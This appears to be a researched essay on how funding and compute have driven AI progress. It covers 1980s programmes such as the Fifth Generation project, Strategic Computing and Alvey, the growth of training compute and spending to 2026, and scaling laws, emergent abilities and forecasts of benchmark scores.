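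*AI winter*, a Wikipedia article, dates the two main periods of reduced AI funding and interest to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Researchers still made progress in both, which is some evidence that money doesn't set the pace. Stanford researchers developed MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections, mostly during the first period, and LeCun's postcode reader dates from the second. These examples don't show that the cuts were harmless, since nobody knows what the cancelled projects would have produced. And because sponsors cut funding after disappointing results, the problems that led to a cut may also explain slow progress after it.

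### The Fifth Generation's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. MITI wanted to strengthen Japan's computer makers and answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' inventions. The early plans also strongly emphasized AI and computers that would be easier to talk to.

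According to *Aim of the Project*, a statement from the project's research centre (ICOT), the planners thought future computers would work mainly by drawing logical inferences from stored knowledge, so they chose logic programming as the foundation for both the software and the machines.

In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out how to reach the answer. Suppose a program states that Ann is Ben's parent, that Ben is Cara's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Cara's grandparent, the computer looks for facts that satisfy the rule and finds Ann. Each step is one logical inference, and ICOT measured its machines' speed in inferences per second. A harder question has many possible lines of reasoning, which different processors can follow at the same time. More processors should therefore mean faster reasoning, which was an early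 scaling argument that counted inferences instead of FLOP.

The plan's two halves, logic programming and parallel hardware, were hard to combine. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. Going back is awkward when hundreds of processors have already acted on the first choice. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) notes that ICOT changed languages at this point. In the new language, KL1, a program cannot go back once it has chosen a rule. That suited parallel machines, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search and had to write their own.

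ICOT did build what it had planned. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) reports that ICOT's system reached 150 million inferences a second, within the intended range. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes machines with about 1,000 processors. Some programs on them sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and one of these programs proved several open results about quasigroups, a type of algebraic structure. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) calls the project an "outstanding success". That verdict should be discounted somewhat, because the organisers invited foreign evaluators who had worked with ICOT, and Bibel had shared its leaders' vision since 1979.

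Even sympathetic evaluators saw that few people wanted the results. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, wrote that ICOT's applications showed that logic programming was practical but did not show "its conclusive superiority". He attributed this to the short time left for writing applications and, more importantly, to the fact that the people writing them did not need them. According to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the computer makers became disenchanted. A committee appointed by MITI admired the academic work but thought it was too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years.

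In 1991 the project still had ¥7.2 billion for the year, 90 researchers at ICOT and 500 people at partner companies. The budget halved in 1992, but ICOT had already spent nearly a decade on the work, so a lack of money was not the obvious problem.

Speed does not explain much either. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) observed that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the project's main failure. ICOT's programs at first ran only on its own machines, so its researchers spent two more years adapting them to ordinary computers. By Uchida's figures, one DEC workstation then performed 3.7 million inferences a second. About 40 such workstations would have equalled the total speed of the custom-built system, ignoring the time lost in coordinating them. ICOT had built hardware to suit its own idea, trying to avoid what Hooker later called the hardware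 lottery, but mass-produced chips overtook that hardware.

That explains the commercial failure, but it also created a good test of the scientific bet. From 1993 the software was free and ran on ordinary computers, which became enormously faster over the decades. The same programs did not become much more intelligent on the faster machines, though they should have, with little change, if slow hardware had been the main obstacle. One likely reason is that people had to supply so much of the knowledge, and extra processors did not speed up that work. ICOT's legal reasoning system needed experts to describe more cases and rules, and biologists had to draw hundreds of diagrams of chemical reactions before programmers could write them in ICOT's language.

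A defender of logic programming could reply that nobody has ever spent as much on it as companies now spend on neural networks. Faster computers did help with problems whose facts and rules were all stated in advance, such as the quasigroup proofs and EQP's algebra proof. But the project aimed at much more than mathematics, and its approach was wrong for that, or at least missing a large part.

### Strategic Computing and Alvey

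The US responded to Japan with a bigger programme that covered more kinds of research. In 1983, DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion over ten years. *Strategic Computing Initiative* quotes the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote that the intended machine would run ten billion instructions a second to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". That speed, 10,000 MIPS, was about 10,000 times that of a typical AI computer of the period, but still 10,000 times slower than the 100 million MIPS Moravec estimated full AI would need.

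DARPA promised a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes an argument inside the agency over whether to make such promises. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought research was too uncertain for anyone to name its products in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, promised specific products because he needed to win support in Washington.

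According to the National Research Council, federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share going to applied work rose from 58% to 69%. More than 20 of Strategic Computing's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. The AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 worried that sponsors would pick the wrong targets in just this way.

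Contractors struggled to meet the milestones because either the AI did not work well enough or they could not fit it into larger systems. Many relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. McCarthy called these "brittle", since a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes that the programme "over-promised and under-delivered".

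The Army's vehicle was held back partly by slow hardware. According to Moravec's history, following a road took about 100 MIPS, which typical AI programs did not have until the mid-1990s. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* also reports that a lack of cheap computing power was among the main worries of DARPA's researchers in the early 1980s. DARPA returned to autonomous driving in the 2000s with its Grand Challenge races, which led to the first self-driving cars. A faster processor would have helped a pilot's assistant built on brittle rules much less, because the rules would still have limited what it could do.

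Britain's Alvey programme offers the least evidence about progress toward AGI. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, shows that ministers backed research on the scale of £350 million over five years, with the state paying half the cost of industrial work. They rejected a proposal to pay 90% for some projects because they feared that companies would not be committed enough. The programme covered microelectronics and software as well as AI. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* praises it for getting rival companies and universities to work together and for attracting scientists back to Britain. Those are reasonable aims for an industrial policy, but achieving them reveals little about whether funding speeds progress toward AGI. By 1987 a committee wanted another $1.5 billion to extend Alvey's results. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer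 Project* reports that $700 million of it was for applications, which suggests that much of the research had yet to reach users.

### Returns on the money, and a cheaper bet

There is a good case that the public got value from these programmes. The National Research Council credits DARPA with creating AI as a scientific discipline and calls the returns to the US economy and national security enormous. Speech recognition led to several commercial products. DARPA also paid for computer networks and for MOSIS, a service that made it much cheaper for researchers to have experimental chips manufactured. DARPA officials later said that DART, a logistics program that helped plan military transport during the 1991 Gulf War, had saved enough to repay thirty years of spending on AI. DARPA had an interest in that calculation, but the benefit was large even if the officials greatly overstated the savings.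 In Japan, about 30 people from the Fifth Generation project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

A programme can repay its cost without bringing AGI closer. The National Research Council argues strongly for federal funding, but acknowledges that none of the commercially successful systems had shown general human intelligence. It also argues that sponsors who do not know which approach will work should fund several, because the best speech recognition products came from statistics, outside mainstream AI, and nobody could have predicted that.

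The history of neural networks supports the same advice. They were out of fashion for much of this period, but the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a small programme, led by Hinton, to connect researchers who still believed in neural networks, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so its total cost before AlexNet in 2012 was probably about 1% of what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation.

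The comparison makes small grants look more effective than they were. Universities paid most of the salaries, and others had paid for the graphics chips and labelled photographs that AlexNet needed. People also remember CIFAR because the research it backed succeeded, while many other small programmes failed. Still, CIFAR supported work on an unfashionable method until the hardware was ready, and a larger budget for expert systems would not have done that.

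### The Manhattan and Apollo analogy

People who call for a crash programme in AI often cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, both of which began with most of the necessary science in place. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and produced an atomic bomb in roughly three years. Chemists and physicists had discovered nuclear fission by early 1939, and by 1940 physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. Apollo cost about $25 billion and put people on the Moon in eight years. When President Kennedy proposed the landing in 1961, a person had already orbited the Earth.

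Those projects still faced serious uncertainty. The Manhattan Project paid for several ways of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work, and its scientists had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb. But scientists on these projects could list the plausible methods and calculate what each had to achieve. Large budgets are very useful then because they let a project try all the methods at once.

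The National Research Council contrasts Apollo, which was mainly engineering on an established scientific base, with Strategic Computing, which needed fundamental advances in the technology itself. In the 1980s nobody could calculate how many rules or instructions per second a thinking machine required, and DARPA's target differed from Moravec's by a factor of ten thousand. Speech recognition most resembled Apollo, because the Bakers had a method and could measure how much faster their computer needed to be.

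Present-day AI is closer to Apollo than the programmes of the 1980s were. Scaling laws let a laboratory estimate a model's pretraining loss before paying for the full training run, so engineers can plan a large project around that estimate. But nobody has a formula for predicting from the loss whether a model could do most intellectual work, and people do not agree on what AGI would have to do. The comparison with Apollo therefore holds for building a better text predictor, but it extends to AGI only if present methods are enough to get there.

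Even if the comparison with Apollo were perfect, it would only suggest that heavy spending can make AGI arrive earlier, not that progress would keep speeding up. Apollo got people to the Moon sooner, at great expense, but NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and nobody walked on the Moon for more than half a century after 1972.

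## How fast have compute and spending grown, and can they keep growing?

Unlike Apollo's budget, spending on AI had not peaked by late 2026 and was still rising steeply. Developers had been multiplying the compute used for their largest models since 2012.

### Training compute since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made this growth widely known. OpenAI's researchers estimated training compute in two ways. When they knew a network's design, they counted the operations it performed on each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the speed of the chips by the training time, usually assuming the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, both methods gave about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, took more than 300,000 times as much. On the best-fitting line, training compute doubled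 every 3.4 months, which is growth of more than 11x a year.

That rate did not last. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend line implied about ten doublings. AlphaGo Zero had made the line steeper than it should have been, because most of its training compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero from its preferred estimate for the largest models because including it makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

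In a broader count in 2022, Epoch AI found three trends in training compute: slow growth before 2010, growth of about 4x a year from 2010, and slower growth among very large models from 2016 onwards. By May 2024 it had three times as many estimates and found almost the same rate for notable models, 4.1x a year since 2010. ("Notable" covers models that set a record, drew many citations, were historically important or reached many users.) Compute for models that ranked among the ten largest at their release grew faster at first, by about 7x a year up to mid-2020, but by only about 4.2x a year after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, but that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which take longer to build.

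A rough check gives a similar growth rate. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a billion times the compute used for AlexNet thirteen years earlier, or growth of about 5x a year. Estimates for newer models are less reliable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

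Training compute has grown exponentially, but its growth rate has fallen since the 2010s. In the first section's worked example, this pattern leads to steady or slowing progress unless something other than training compute compensates.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI also splits the growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year, developers of the largest models used about 1.7x as many chips as the year before, ran them about 1.5x as long and got about 1.4x as much speed from each. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to about 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the total of 4.2x, because some models' records lack one of the figures.

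Extra chips and longer runs, which both cost money, increase the chip time used in training by about 2.6x a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar estimate for spending, with the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rising 2.4x a year since 2016. Faster chips alone would have increased training compute by about 1.4x a year, or one doubling every two years. OpenAI found the same pace for learning systems between 1959 and 2012. Compute has grown faster since then mostly because developers became willing to pay for much larger runs and learned how to use thousands of chips at once.

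Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely. A rival that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a model that takes three years to train may be out of date when it is finished. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, the 4.2x yearly growth in training compute would fall to about 2.7x.

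### Capital spending and the world's stock of chips

Five companies account for much of the spending. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' spending equalled 2.3% of US GDP, though some of it went abroad. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were much smaller, and the closest American precedent is probably the railway boom after the Civil War.

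Computing capacity has grown more steadily than spending. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the increase since the start of 2022 at a thousandfold, but Emberson's rate implies only about 200-fold by the middle of 2026.

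Chip sales are a better guide to future growth in total AI computing capacity than the total's past growth. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to the same rate, because recent chips make up most of the total.

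The newest figures show signs of both a slowdown and a speed-up. Growth has fallen further since 2024, but the fall is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Computing power per dollar has historically risen about 30% a year. If that continues, spending growth of 118% would buy about 2.8 times as much capacity, slightly more than the recent trend.

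| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of learning systems | 1959–2012 | 1.4x | OpenAI |
| Compute of the largest runs | 2012–2018 | About 11x | OpenAI |
| Compute of notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | Epoch AI |
| Compute of the ten largest models | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | Epoch AI |
| Cost of the largest runs | From 2016 | 2.4x | Cottier and colleagues |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | From 2022 | 3.3x | Emberson |
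| New capacity sold each quarter | From 2024 | 2.5x | Juniewicz and You |

The leading laboratories have outpaced the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

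### What laboratories do with their compute

Only a small part of a laboratory's compute goes into the training runs that appear in these trends. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents shown to investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute 9.6% of the $5 billion to the final training runs of released models, which is about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

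Denain and Wu found similar shares at two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share would drop to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. All these figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.

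If experiments are the main expense, a company that can see which ones worked should be able to catch up cheaply. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Three companies are too few to show whether it's right.

By 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Its cloud bill that year was reportedly about $16 billion, or roughly $8 billion for each. On these rough figures, spending on research compute rose by a bit more than half, while spending on serving users more than quadrupled. Well over half of the additional money went to serving users. OpenAI's total compute is therefore a poor measure of how much its research effort grew.

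Anthropic moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and, by the article's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so the chips it keeps for research could otherwise serve them.

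Some of that research compute now runs AI systems that do research themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories regularly publish how they allocate compute. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. It is the share of research compute used for AI-driven research according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), but safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If EconoTimes is right, about 12% of Anthropic's research compute goes to a use that barely existed a few years ago and that estimates of training compute leave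 out.

### Money followed results

The two largest surges in AI compute came after visible results, whereas the claim treats money as a cause of progress. Before AlexNet's win in 2012, researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning. According to OpenAI, most of the large results of the next two years used one to eight graphics chips, and those of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

Ten years later, the advance again came before the spending, and the spending was far larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. OpenAI had trained both ChatGPT and GPT-4, which followed a few months later, before the extra chips arrived. Second Thoughts points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, a huge amount of text was digital, and most office work took place on computers.

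Chip sales surged after ChatGPT's release, but training compute shows little sign of having grown faster. If training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest model of March 2023 would have used between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. Training compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, close to the older trend, but the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x is wide enough to hide a moderate acceleration. Much of the new money went into more chips and more users, while the largest training runs kept growing at about their old rate.

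OpenAI also found that AI winters, when funding was cut, and periods of excitement had surprisingly little effect on the compute used to train learning systems between 1959 and 2012. It counted the total operations behind well-known results, and that total rises if a program runs for longer, so the finding may be compatible with Moravec's account of AI programs stuck at 1 MIPS for thirty years. OpenAI considered its older estimates accurate only to about a factor of ten, and it left out expert systems, which received much of the money in the 1980s.

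Since 2022, spending has helped produce better models, and better models have attracted customers and investors whose money buys more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion in October, according to figures in Understanding AI, and the company orders much of its compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A given year's spending therefore partly reflects the previous year's success. This means that a simultaneous rise in spending and capability is little evidence of which one is driving the other.

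Companies that paid for AI with money from elsewhere offer a cleaner comparison. Meta's advertising business and Musk's backing of xAI let both companies buy compute without first having a leading model. Second Thoughts judged in 2026 that neither was keeping up with OpenAI or Anthropic, even though xAI had done the largest training run on record. xAI later agreed to rent one of its two giant data centres to Anthropic. Two companies don't prove much, and both did build capable models, but their experience suggests that some of the progress that seems to come from compute at the leading laboratories comes from their existing skill at AI.

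Investors attracted by a method's success will mostly fund more of that method, which also helps explain the complaint that little of the money reaches basic research or unfashionable designs.

### The slowdown that CSET forecast

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that growth in training compute would soon slow and said it might already be slowing. Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion as data moved between processors. CSET thought it "almost certain" that developers could not manage all three problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had similarly warned that OpenAI's trend would quickly become unaffordable.

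Both were right that the 3.4-month doubling would not last. At that rate, the compute of the largest run would have grown about 200,000-fold in the five years after GPT-3 in 2020, but Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. That is still growth of more than 4x a year. By CSET's own figure, compute for the largest models grew 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or a little over 5x a year. The slowdown was therefore mild, and it did not force the change of strategy that CSET expected. CSET thought researchers would turn to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but most of the money went to general-purpose models.

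CSET's three obstacles were real, but investors paid the higher costs, chipmakers expanded production, and developers learned to spread a single training run across several clusters, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. CSET did not anticipate ChatGPT's success. Any estimate of what developers can afford depends on an assumed budget, and a successful product can multiply that budget within a year. Forecasters could make the opposite mistake if they assume that budgets will keep multiplying and the next products disappoint.

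### Power, chips and money after 2026

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electric power and chip supply as the tightest limits. A run of that size would use 400 times Grok 4's compute. To reach it in 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.3x a year, which is somewhat below the historical rate.

Electric power will eventually limit growth, because the leading laboratories' use of it has been tripling every year. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Five more years of tripling would bring it to about 460 gigawatts, roughly what the United States now uses on average. OpenAI plans to grow more slowly. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that 12 gigawatts would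 mean growth of 2.5x a year.

Local opposition could make new sites harder to find. Many candidates in the November 2026 US elections campaigned against data centres, and their party won both houses of Congress. So far, though, the size of the largest AI data centre has kept doubling every seven months.

The supply of chips is a less obvious problem, because the leading laboratories have been growing partly by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would pass 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry does. The rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that they are already in short supply. The industry also still depends on one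 company, TSMC in Taiwan, to make most advanced chips.

Epoch AI estimates that once the laboratories have no more chips to take over from others, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing 4x a year, even with cheaper computing. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

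Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle also now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares during 2026. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. But revenue is growing quickly. Understanding AI cites an estimate that revenue across the AI industry was running at $345 billion a year in October, 4.2 times as much as a year before. If it keeps growing at close to that rate, the companies can pay for much of the expansion from sales.

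Data is the hardest limit to quantify. Developers got a one-time gain from training on text that people had already written. They now use part of their research compute to produce synthetic data, so a shortage of text partly becomes a need for more chips.

Given these limits, growth is much more likely to slow after about 2028 than to halt. Even if capital spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each generation of chips would do more computation per dollar than the last.

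## How reliably does more compute make a model more capable?

Companies keep paying for larger training runs partly because the results have followed simple formulas. These formulas forecast how well a model will predict text, but they forecast less reliably which tasks it will be able to do.

### The first scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. They trained versions of leading neural networks for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of the same data, roughly doubling the slice each time. In all four fields, error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage.

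That percentage varied a lot between tasks. In speech recognition, doubling the data cut errors by about 19%, so halving them took about ten times as much data. In predicting the next word, doubling the data cut the loss by only 4.4%, so halving it would take about 39,000 times as much. The power law also didn't hold for very small datasets. Image classifiers, for example, did no better than guessing until they had about 25 pictures per category. The team expected every curve to flatten eventually as the data grew, partly because some examples are mislabeled.

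Better network designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster as data grew, so a better design worked like a one-off increase in resources.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar laws for transformers while most of them were at OpenAI. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and their largest dataset had 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Loss fell as a power law with model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back. The shape of the network hardly mattered. When compute was well used, loss was proportional to

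C^(−0.05), where C is training compute.

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The table starts from a loss of 3.

| Training compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3.00 | |
| 10x | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100x | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000x | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above, and the loss falls by slightly less each time. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. If compute grows 4x a year, that takes ten years, and the loss falls by about 7% every year. The loss falls by a steady percentage only if compute grows by a constant factor each year. If a developer instead starts with one unit of compute and adds one unit a year, the loss falls by 3.4% in the first year but by only 0.5% in the tenth.

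Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling law would fail at some point, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas began to contradict each other at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 later used about 20 times that much compute, but by then researchers had changed how they trained models.

### Chinchilla's formula

The new recipe came from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their results:

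loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that set how large these two terms are and how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

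Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule in every run for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Short runs therefore performed worse than they could have, which made extra data look less useful.

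DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The gain counts as algorithmic progress because it took no extra compute.

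*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of DeepMind's data from the coloured dots in a chart, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants were wrong.

| Constant | DeepMind's published value | Re-estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

DeepMind's researchers later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, so the practical advice did not change.

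With the new constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974.

Ten times the compute, split equally between size and data, would bring it down to 1.921. That is only 2.7% lower, compared with 11% under Kaplan's law, because most of the remaining loss is the floor. But small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, just 1.3% worse than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. (DeepMind had also made a few smaller changes to its training method.)

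*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change a scaling-law study's conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check them. In *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula had about a sixth of the error of Chinchilla's formula in one test of long-range extrapolation, but it did only slightly better when both were fitted to more complete data.

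Developers now also deliberately depart from Chinchilla's recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. A larger model would have reached a lower loss with the same training compute, but a smaller one is cheaper to run.

### Emergent abilities

Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, while users want particular abilities, such as writing a program that works. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve results on useful tasks. They also warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

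Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This only partly supports the case for breakthroughs, because more compute might suddenly produce new abilities, but nobody could say in advance which ones or when.

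Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps were a "mirage" caused by how researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time answers 11% of questions correctly. At 90% per token it answers 35% correctly, and at 99% it answers 90% correctly. Gradual improvement on each token therefore produces a sharp rise in the score.

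Scoring methods do not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, and harder versions of the task require more layers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that less strict scoring smooths out some jumps but not all. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

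"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many sudden jumps in ability appear because the metric gives no credit for partly correct answers. This is probably right about many benchmark results, but it matters less to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer, for example, fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. A model that improves gradually at each step of a task can therefore become useful for the whole task quite suddenly.

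### Forecasting benchmark scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse as the models improved at predicting text. The set-up also mattered. On a test of common sense, scores moved up and down in one study but improved steadily in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. These results may be too pessimistic about large models, since the second study used no models with more than a billion parameters.

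A team at Apple had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, with separate constants for each benchmark. Then they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

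That is accurate enough to help plan a training run. But at 4x a year, compute grows 6.7-fold in under a year and a half, so this was a short-range forecast. The team also excluded any run that scored within five points of guessing from the fit. Their method can therefore predict how a model will improve at a task it already does clearly better than guessing, but not when it will reach that level. OpenAI had made a longer-range forecast for GPT-4, predicting its average result on a set of programming problems across a thousandfold increase in compute, although results on individual problems did not always follow the trend.

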